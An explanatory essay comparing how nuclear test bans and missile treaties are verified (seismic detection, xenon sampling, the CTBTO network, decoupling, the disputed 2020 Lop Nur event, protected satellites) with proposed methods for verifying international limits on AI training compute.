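# Monitoring Without Consent and Verification That Needs the Host State: From Nuclear Test Bans to Limits on AI Computing

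## What can be checked from outside and what needs permission

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) uses "verification" to mean the process by which one country assesses whether another is keeping to an arms control agreement. The term has the same meaning for agreements about other technologies. How much of this work a country can do alone depends on what it needs to observe. When a state explodes a nuclear device underground, the shock travels through the Earth, and seismometers in other countries record it without the testing state's consent. When a company or government trains a large AI model, it runs one long computation on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and no comparable signal reaches instruments abroad.

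*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the signals that outside monitors might hope to use. The chips exchange a great deal of data during training, but that traffic stays on the data center's internal network. The outside connection carries modest, intermittent traffic, such as data downloads, software updates and occasional saved copies of the model, and an operator can cut the training network off from the internet altogether. Cooling compressors and fans make the ground vibrate, so a seismic sensor could in principle detect a data center. The sensor would have to be near the building, so it would be useful for confirming a suspicion but nearly useless for searching a country.

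Even in the nuclear case, recording a shock does not always reveal its cause. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year; Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required inspectors on the ground.

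### A scale of cooperation

A state's national technical means are its own satellites, radars, seismometers and other tools for watching another state from outside without permission. Cooperative verification works only while the state being checked (the host state) allows it, and it relies on declarations of sites and stocks, visits by inspectors, or monitoring equipment left running on the host state's soil. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes cooperative verification as a two-sided effort in which one state tries to demonstrate its compliance in a way it can accept politically, and the other examines whatever evidence it can get.

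The line between checking from outside and checking with permission was never sharp, partly by design. Krass noted in a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that the arms treaties of the period relied on national technical means without defining them. American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive tools with the Soviets, and a partial list might have left the unlisted tools without the treaty's protection. The study arranged monitoring techniques as a range, with national technical means at one end. A graded scale fits the practice better than two categories, and five steps cover the nuclear and AI cases.

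A state can monitor some limits without anyone else's help. Harack and colleagues give the example of the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, which needed no cooperative checks because the parties thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup from one another.

On the next step of the scale, the tools still belong to the watching state, but a treaty protects their use. Krepon traces this protection to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its companion agreement on offensive missiles, the first to protect monitoring satellites. The parties to such agreements promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or use concealment that would defeat them. If the promise lapses, the satellites keep flying, but the host is free to hide things from them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) asks more of the host, proposing "cooperative technical means" under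 which it would, for instance, open its missile silo doors when a satellite passes overhead. No foreigner enters the country, but the method fails if the host stops opening the doors, so it belongs further along the scale than the satellites it relies on.

In the middle of the scale, third states or suppliers hold the evidence, such as exporting countries' customs records and chip makers' sales ledgers. The host cannot cut off this source by itself, although it can try to buy elsewhere or produce at home.

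Other methods start from the host's declarations. Harack and colleagues explain that agreements rely on declarations because a state can easily show that a declared site exists and what it contains, but it is very hard to show that no undeclared site exists. Declarations give inspectors a finite list of concrete claims to test. When the declared item is scarce, they also help inspectors estimate how much the host could be hiding, because the more of a known total it accounts for, the less it can have put aside. This check fails if the host has produced more in secret, because its declarations could then match the known total while the extra items stay hidden.

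The verification methods that most need permission depend on the host state continuing to grant physical access. Inspectors must be able to return and examine seals, and cameras and meters must keep running. These methods produce the richest evidence, but the host can also end them fastest.

States rarely get the most intrusive access on the scale. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that this is because the access that assures a rival can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. A visit to a data center might show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing capacity, or which sites do military work. Each step along the scale gives the rival more certainty but reveals more of the host state's secrets, and host states take that into account.

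### Chips, data centers, training runs and thresholds

Proposals to limit AI by treaty mostly work through computing hardware, usually called compute. The word can mean either the machines or the amount of calculation they perform, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it in both senses. Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

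An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Many are descended from graphics processors, or GPUs. Analysts usually measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic used for training. A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers. According to Scher and Thiergart, there are tens of thousands worldwide, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of power.

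A training run is the long computation that creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Developers then usually fine-tune the model to shape its behavior. Putting the model to use is called inference. A compute threshold is an agreed amount of computing above which a rule applies. It may be a total for one run, in FLOP, or a speed for an installation, in FLOP/s.

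The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives five reasons to regulate chips rather than data or algorithms. Frontier models need compute; large installations are physical and therefore detectable; chips, unlike files, cannot be copied, so states can deny access to them; their capacity is measurable; and very few companies make them, with TSMC alone manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The case is good for large training runs, but it weakens as better algorithms get more out of each operation, because a fixed compute threshold then permits more capable models every year.

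A threshold in FLOP says nothing about time, and time matters a great deal to anyone hoping to catch a violation. The conversion is simple:

run time = C / (N × f × u)

Here C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of chips, f is the top speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and u is the utilization, the share of that top speed a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so u is well below 1.

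A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization would take about 290 days. At full speed, the chips could together do 10^4 × 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization they would do 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and dividing 10^26 by that gives 2.5 × 10^7 seconds.

The result scales in direct proportion, so it is easy to see what the thresholds now under discussion would mean for the same 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the limits in four proposed agreements:

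| Proposal | Ceiling on one training run | Time to reach it on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and co-authors (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | about 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | about 29 days |
| Miotti and co-authors (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | nearly 8 years |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | nearly 8 years |

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes what a verifier has to look for. A modest data center could break the strictest limit over a long weekend, while a violator would need something like 100,000 chips to exceed the loosest ones within a year. This is one reason some proposals also limit speed. Miotti and co-authors would prohibit computing above 10^19 FLOP/s, the nominal speed of 10,000 H100s, and Scher and co-authors would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

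The formula does not require the N chips to be in one building. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a run over several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Any loss would lower u and lengthen the run. If the assumption holds, a state could spread 10,000 chips over ten sites of 1,000, with each site drawing about one megawatt.

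### Ten methods for checking AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to classify methods that could expose a state actively hiding an unauthorized data center or training run. It draws on the literature on AI and older arms control, and on informal conversations with experts. It groups ten methods into three categories. National technical means need no approval from the suspected state, access-dependent methods need that state's approval, and hardware-dependent methods need agreements that include the major makers of advanced chips, because the verification function has to be built into the chip or the equipment around it.

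The methods and evasions in the table come from Wasil and colleagues. The last column relates each method to the scale of cooperation.

| Category | Method | A way to evade it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing (satellite and aerial images, infrared) | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water | Nobody's for satellites; overflight needs airspace access |
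| National technical means | Whistleblowers | Secrecy; a very small team | Insiders able to get word out |
| National technical means | Energy monitoring | Put the data center inside a power plant | Nobody's if spies obtain the grid data; otherwise the utility's |
| National technical means | Customs data analysis | Make chips at home; use older ones | Trading partners |
| National technical means | Financial intelligence | Shell companies | Banks and their regulators |
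| Access-dependent | Data center inspections | Hide hardware; doctor the logs | The host state |
| Access-dependent | Chip factory inspections | Hide a production line | The state where the factory stands |
| Access-dependent | AI developer inspections | Hide code; move the work to an unregistered organization | The host state |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Alter the chip; fake its location | Chip makers, and a host that leaves the function intact |
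| Hardware-dependent | Chip-based reporting | Modify the chip's built-in software; distribute the training | Chip makers, and a host that leaves the function intact |

The first category is broader than the Cold War term from which it takes its name. Satellites can work without another state's cooperation, but customs analysis depends on the records of the countries that ship the goods, and a state can stop a whistleblower it employs from reaching the outside world, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. They also call energy monitoring plausible in theory and unproven in practice. All their evidence is precedent from other fields. For chip-based reporting, the closest they found was a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose built-in software detected when owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This shows that a chip can recognize a type of work, but not how well it would resist a government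 determined to disable the function.

Wasil and colleagues called their list an initial step, and later authors have refined it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by what each needs to operate. Satellites can be used unilaterally, aircraft need access to the airspace, and power monitoring needs the utility's help. Wasil and colleagues had counted the last two as national technical means, so this sorting moves them toward the cooperative end. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) grades methods by readiness. It rates physical inspection as deployable today, but visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

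Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task differently. A verifier must confirm that declared computing is what the host claims, and must also confirm that no large undeclared computing exists. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. For these jobs they propose six largely independent layers of checking:

- security features inside the chips
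- devices that intercept the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They describe only the last layer as possibly feasible for one state acting alone. They list satellite images among the less robust supplements, not as a layer.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Unilateral methods can show broadly what a rival is doing, such as its investment in chips and power plants, and they limit how much a state can misreport without being caught. They cannot reliably establish whether a rival's computations obey a rule. Satellite images can lead an analyst to a large data center, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

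These groups overlap (Miles Brundage, for example, co-wrote both the Harack and the Baker reports), so their agreement is weaker support than four separate findings would be. Nobody has yet tried the methods on a state that was hiding a training run. The conclusion still seems sound, because C, the quantity that the proposed treaties limit, measures what chips did, and the only records of that are inside the host's buildings.

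### Three questions for every case

The nuclear and the AI cases differ in almost every technical detail, but the same three questions apply to each of them.

Without a state's consent, other states can detect the seismic signal from a nuclear test and see missile silos and submarines in port. For AI, they can observe mainly buildings, power supply and trade in chips. This is the minimum they will know, however bad political conditions become.

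When a state withdraws consent and expels inspectors, they keep what they have learned, but their last count immediately starts to go out of date. Some information is also lost permanently, because nobody can later recover what a camera would have recorded while it was off.

Verifiers need to discover a violation early enough to respond. Daley notes that a system that detects a prohibited AI run only after the developer has finished it and copied the model provides information but no warning. Harack and colleagues observe that breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon, affects how often nuclear inspectors must check. Run time plays a similar part for AI. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 290 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a team that visits every month has nine chances to notice it. On 100,000, the same run takes 29 days and can fit between two visits.

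## Nuclear tests: detection without the tester's consent

An underground nuclear explosion sends a shock through the Earth, and it can also disturb the air above the site and leak radioactive gas, which the wind carries away. All of these signals can cross the testing state's border. The state can weaken them by burying the device deeper or choosing the site's geology carefully, but it cannot stop them after the explosion.

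### How the evidence crosses the border

Seismology supplies most of the evidence on underground tests. The explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock in every direction, which sends out compressional waves (P waves), in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. P waves travel about 8 kilometers a second below the crust, so a station 700 kilometers away records them roughly a minute and a half after the blast. Shear waves (S waves) move the rock from side to side and arrive later. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces much stronger S waves relative to the P waves. Analysts therefore treat a high ratio of P to S waves as a sign of an explosion.

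*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) applies this comparison to explosions at North Korea's test site and to six small aftershocks that followed them in the same rock. At a station in South Korea, the probability that any of the aftershocks belonged with the explosions was below 0.004%, and the explosions lay at least 20 standard deviations from the aftershocks' average. The result applies only to that site's aftershocks, and the paper warns against extending it to natural earthquakes in the area.

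The depth and mechanism of a seismic event also help distinguish earthquakes from explosions. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred about 25 kilometers from the tunnels of China's Lop Nur test site. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) used records from central Asia, Alaska and elsewhere to show that a fault had slipped 20 to 25 kilometers down, about twice as deep as anyone has ever drilled. This ruled out a bomb without anyone having to visit China.

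Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear, below about 20 cycles a second. It fades slowly, and layers of the upper atmosphere bend it back toward the ground, so sensitive barometers can pick up a large explosion thousands of kilometers away. Infrasound is most useful for detecting tests in the open air. An underground test can also produce some, because the ground above it jumps and pushes on the air. Two infrasound stations recorded North Korea's 2013 underground test.

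Radioactive gas is the only one of these signals that can prove an explosion was nuclear, since a large enough charge of ordinary explosives would shake the ground the same way. Fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, which does not react with rock and can seep up through cracks. Xenon-133 loses half its activity about every five days, and xenon-131m every twelve days. Reactors and medical isotope plants also release xenon, but usually in a different mixture from a bomb's, so stations collect the gas from large volumes of air and measure the proportions of each form. Computer models of the winds then trace the air backward to a region where it could have picked up the gas. The method is slow, and it fails if the gas stays in the ground.

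States also use satellites to detect nuclear explosions. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) lists space-based sensors among the top priorities of the US agency that funds most of this research. The agency spent $170 million on them in 2020, compared with less than $10 million on ground-based detection. These sensors detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and are of little use for detecting a test in a tunnel.

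### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its verification network runs in peacetime although the treaty itself has never entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna operates it, on a design that an international Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades testing. The plan calls for 337 facilities:

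| Technology | Planned facilities | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Underground explosions |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 11 stations | Explosions in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations, half of them also equipped for xenon, and 16 laboratories | Fallout particles and gas |

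By February 2026 the organization had certified 307 of them.

Stations send their data, mostly by satellite link, to the International Data Centre in Vienna. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the seismic data are processed. Software compares the average ground motion over a short window with the average over a long one, and flags a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors whose records the software adds together. Background noise partly cancels in the sum, so an array of 16 sensors can in theory detect signals four times weaker than a single sensor. A second program searches for a place and time that would explain the signals at several stations. The finished network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees of arc (about 2,200 kilometers) of any point on Earth.

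Member states get the first automatic list within an hour or two. Analysts then correct the lists and publish a reviewed bulletin. According to Kitov, about 60% of bulletin events start from the last automatic list, and analysts find the rest in other ways.

The bulletin is incomplete. In most regions, the number of earthquakes grows about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude. Kitov plotted more than 5,000 events that the data center found in and around western China between 2003 and 2025, and the count falls below this trend at magnitudes under about 4.0. Below that level the network misses real events, and more of them at smaller magnitudes.

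The CTBTO expresses the detection limit as a yield, the weight of TNT that would release the same energy as the explosion. In a statement on February 6, its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, put the network's capability at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). The limit can be much lower at known test sites, where software can search the noise for signals that resemble a stored record of an earlier explosion. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who say this method may reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

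### North Korea's six tests

Seismologists measure an event of this kind by its body-wave magnitude, mb, which they calculate from the height of the P wave and correct for distance. One unit more means ten times the ground motion. For an explosion in hard rock, with the device packed tightly in place, a standard relation between magnitude and yield is:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). A 1-kiloton blast has a magnitude of 4.45, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75. Turned around, the relation gives the yield from the magnitude:

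Y = 10^((mb − 4.45) / 0.75)

The table applies it to North Korea's tests, using the magnitudes of both the CTBTO and the US Geological Survey (USGS).

| Test | mb, CTBTO | mb, USGS | Yield by the formula | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 kt | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1 to 2 kt | No |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4 to 7 kt | Yes, in Japan 55 days later |
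| January 2016 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3 to 7 kt | Nothing conclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 7 to 14 kt | No |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 160 to 290 kt | South Korea reported traces; nothing conclusive from the CTBTO |

The two agencies process the seismic waves differently, and a difference of 0.2 in magnitude nearly doubles the estimated yield. North Korea also dug its tunnels deep into a mountain, which weakens the signal. Analysts who correct for this depth reach higher yields for the middle tests, around 10 kilotons for 2013. Published estimates for the 2017 test range from about 100 kilotons to more than 250. Outsiders knew at once that North Korea had set off a large explosion, but their estimates of its size still differ by a factor of two or more.

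After North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests, member states received a first automatic estimate of time, place and magnitude in under two hours. In 2013 the estimate took little more than an hour and arrived before North Korea announced the test. The 2006 explosion may have been smaller than the 500 tonnes that the CTBTO now gives as its detection threshold, but more than 20 stations of a half-built network recorded it. The threshold applies worldwide, and the system can detect smaller explosions near good stations.

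Xenon detection was much less dependable. Only two of the six tests produced a clear detection, and the 2009 explosion produced none, although it was larger than the one detected in 2006. The 2013 detection was lucky because it came 55 days after the test, when xenon-133 has fallen to about 1/1,400 of its original activity. The Japanese station could detect it only because gas trapped in the mountain escaped late. The absence of a xenon signal is therefore very weak evidence that no test took place. This hardly mattered in the North Korean case, since the government announced each test itself.

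### Muffling a blast in a cavity

A tester who wants to stay hidden can set off the device in a large underground cavity. In a tight hole, the explosion crushes and melts the surrounding rock and produces strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas has room to expand, so the pressure on the walls stays low enough that they flex and spring back, and the seismic waves are weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. The United States tried it in 1966 with the Sterling explosion in a Mississippi salt dome, and the Soviet Union ran its own experiments.

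According to a 2012 National Academy of Sciences report that Liang summarizes, the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt cavity. The report gives an expected factor of only 20 to 40 for cavities in hard rock. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that achieved factors of 5 to 10. With a factor of 70, a 1-kiloton test looks like a test of 1/70 of a kiloton (14 tonnes), so the formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(1/70) = 4.45 − 1.38 = 3.07.

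| Where a 1-kiloton device explodes | Muffling factor | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in hard rock | 1 | 1,000 tonnes | 4.5 |
| Long cavity, like a tunnel | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 tonnes | 3.7 to 3.9 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 25 to 50 tonnes | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 14 tonnes | 3.1 |

All the muffled cases fall below the magnitude at which Kitov found the bulletin for western China complete. Natural events are also much more common at these lower magnitudes. If earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, about 24 of magnitude 3.1 occur for every one of magnitude 4.5. Blasts at mines and quarries add to the number of events.

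Muffling a nuclear test in an underground cavity requires a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that 1 kiloton needs a cavity about 20 meters in radius, or some 33,500 cubic meters. The volume is proportional to the yield, so 10 kilotons would need about 335,000 cubic meters, which means nearly 900,000 tonnes of rock to remove and hide from satellites. Gas may escape through cracks in hard rock, and Kitov concludes that only thick salt contains it reliably, which limits the choice of sites. The tester also cannot know in advance how well the cavity will muffle the blast, an uncertainty that the 2012 report called a difficult technical challenge.

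Small tests still have some military value. According to the same report, explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs, and tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could improve or validate some implosion designs, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear core. A state that had already tested at full yield would learn more from small tests than a beginner would.

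How seriously to take the risk of evasion has always been partly a political question. Both sides of the debate over a complete test ban had real physics to support them. Daley recounts how opponents emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and the consequences of being caught.

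### Whose permission the system needs

Remote detection of nuclear tests requires the consent of the states that host monitoring stations, but not the tester's. Every station stands on some state's territory, and staff there maintain it. North Korea never signed the treaty and hosts no stations, so it could not shut any down. Instruments in South Korea, Russia, Japan and further away recorded its tests. The system was independent of North Korea because other states were willing to host those instruments.

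A very large state is in a stronger position to limit what the system detects. Russia hosts around 30 of the system's facilities, and much of its territory is far from any foreign station. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The system's seismic and infrasound stations recorded the event. The radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data within two days, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo had stopped by August 13. These stations could have collected particles or gas from the accident. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the operators had reported communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said sending such data was voluntary. Some stations resumed operation later that month and began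 sending their backlog.

The accident broke no ban because it was not a nuclear test, but it shows which parts of the system a host can interrupt. Russia could stop its own stations from reporting what was in the air, but the shock had already reached instruments elsewhere. If Russia withdrew completely, foreign stations would still record seismic evidence of a sizable test, though the detection threshold in the Russian interior would be higher. Withdrawal would weaken gas evidence more, because a plume thins out and decays on its way to a foreign station.

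Consent matters most for on-site inspections, which cannot take place until the treaty enters into force. Any member state could then request one. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and approval would require at least 30 votes. The inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. They could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across in any direction. The host could shield unrelated secrets but could not refuse the inspectors entry.

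None of this will be available until all 44 states listed in the treaty ratify it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the meantime the organization practices inspections. In November 2026 Floyd told Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, about an exercise in Namibia with some 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. One team plays the inspectors, and others play the inspected state and the states that requested the inspection. The organizers have planted evidence for the inspectors to find.

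### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 negotiations on a complete ban centered on the same need. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but Daley points out that no seismologist had produced either number. Each government's number reflected how much doubt it would accept, and the Soviet government also had to weigh the risk that inspectors would spy. The American figure had already fallen from about 20 at the start of the decade, as seismology improved and Washington looked for a deal.

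In an invented example, seismologists cannot explain 70 events a year in the Soviet Union, five of those events are secret tests, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. Seven visits would give them about a 42% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about a 20% chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious events would do better, and either chance might deter a cheater. The calculation does not show how much risk is acceptable.

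### The event of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons and had used decoupling to hide it. He dated one "yield producing nuclear test" to June 22, 2020, according to the passage reproduced by Deep Cuts, a commission of arms control experts. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang notes that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

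Floyd said the same day that, at the time DiNanno had given, the monitoring system had found nothing that matched "the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which its ambassador in Vienna cited these words as a refutation. On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75. The organization then reported in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at that time, both far below the 500-tonne level, and that no one could assess their cause with confidence from the data.

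The two statements are compatible. The system had found nothing that looked like a test in the range where it can recognize one, but below that range it had found something it could not identify. The first statement therefore supported China less than the ambassador made it sound.

The formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 to about 5 tonnes of tightly packed explosive. An explosion in a cavity produces a weaker signal, so the same magnitude could come from 110 to 220 tonnes in hard rock, where the reduction factor is 20 to 40, or about 380 tonnes with the record factor for salt. These figures are rough because seismologists fitted the relation to larger explosions. The same signal could come from a muffled nuclear device of a couple of hundred tonnes, a modest mine blast or a small earthquake. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake education group in California, lists much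 larger magnitudes, 4.9 to 6.5, for China's known tests between 1990 and 1996.

The location is no more certain. According to a Reuters story in ThePrint, the important record came from one station of the international monitoring system, PS23 in Kazakhstan. The station is more than 700 kilometers from the test site. The CTBTO's approximate coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometers apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, places them well over 100 kilometers from the test site.

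NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a small signal at 9:18, with P waves that were strong compared with the S waves, as an explosion would produce. But the foundation warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

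Other remote evidence has not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnel area without leaving a visible trace. Kitov reprocessed the monitoring system's data for June 21 to 23 with a template method and found 30 candidate events in the wider region, where the reviewed bulletin had one. Twenty of the 30 fell in the same nine hours of the day, which Kitov takes as a sign of mining and other industry. Analysts have not reviewed the candidates, which still show how much activity falls below the bulletin's threshold.

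Experts also disagree about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang points out that China's known tests there took place in granite or other rock, where the muffling factor is much lower. Liang's point seems stronger, since a dry lake bed does not provide the thick salt that a sealed cavity needs. But a lower muffling factor only reduces the yield that China could have hidden and does not show that China hid nothing.

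There is even some doubt about what would count as a violation, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, as Rodgers and Bermudez note. The United States reads it as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and no seismometer can detect a reaction that releases the energy of a few kilograms of TNT. The United States may have other evidence, but according to NPR a US official would not say whether it does. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that no other government had confirmed the charge by February 17.

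In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington had been "quietly holding talks" with Beijing about China's arsenal amid doubts over its compliance, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). China again denied testing, according to a summary by the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, and the talks covered new verification mechanisms rather than a treaty on weapons numbers.

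On September 30 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the aim was to imitate the kind of muffled test that Washington accuses China of conducting. The results could make future signals easier to interpret, and perhaps the earlier one too.

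In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the two countries had discussed a more direct approach, visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, added that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, which Rodgers and Bermudez had recommended earlier in the year. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 to talk about nuclear risks but reached only modest agreements, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

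Visits would make later tests harder to hide, but they would probably come too late for the 2020 event. Any xenon from it decayed within months. So did any argon-37, a gas with a 35-day half-life that inspectors look for because neutrons from a nuclear explosion create it in the surrounding rock. Longer-lived debris would still lie in the cavity, if there is one. Inspectors would have to know where to drill to find it, but the CTBTO's two approximate locations are too far apart to fit inside a single inspection area under the treaty.

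## Missile treaties: protected satellites and the end of New START inspections

A nuclear test shakes the ground in other countries, but a missile in its silo gives off no signal that instruments abroad can detect. A state that wants to limit a rival's missiles has to find and count them. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could both do this with satellites, and in 1972 they signed two agreements that relied on it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted systems for shooting down incoming missiles, and SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

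In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or defeat it by deliberate concealment. Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, quotes the article in full. The article ends with an exception to the ban on concealment that let both sides keep their existing ways of building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

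### Limits that satellites could check

The Soviet government would not admit foreign inspectors in 1972, so the negotiators limited things that a camera in orbit could count. Missiles were unsuitable because a state can keep spares in a warehouse. Launchers are much harder to hide. According to Morić and Korda, the hole for one US Minuteman missile is about 24 meters deep and 7.6 meters wide, so builders had to dig out some 1,100 cubic meters of earth with heavy machinery. Submarines are built in a few well-known shipyards and return to port regularly. Heavy bombers, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 added to the count, stand in the open at air bases.

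The launcher freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. In the 1970s both countries were fitting their missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, so the number of warheads rose by thousands while the freeze held. Under SALT II, once a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. This rule required each side to follow the other's flight tests closely, but not to inspect its silos. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year. According to Morić and Korda, both countries nevertheless observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections.

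### Encrypted telemetry

During a flight test, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration, its fuel flow and the moment each stage separates. Engineers on the ground need this data, called telemetry, but foreign ships, aircraft and listening stations can record it too. An analyst who can estimate the engine's thrust can divide it by the acceleration to get the missile's mass. The mass left near the end of powered flight shows roughly how heavy a load the missile can carry. SALT II limited changes in that load, so telemetry was evidence of whether a country was complying.

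Some of this listening depended on other countries' consent. In early 1979, a few months before SALT II was signed, the United States lost two stations in Iran because of the revolution there. The stations were near the Soviet border and had monitored launches from the main Soviet test range in Kazakhstan.

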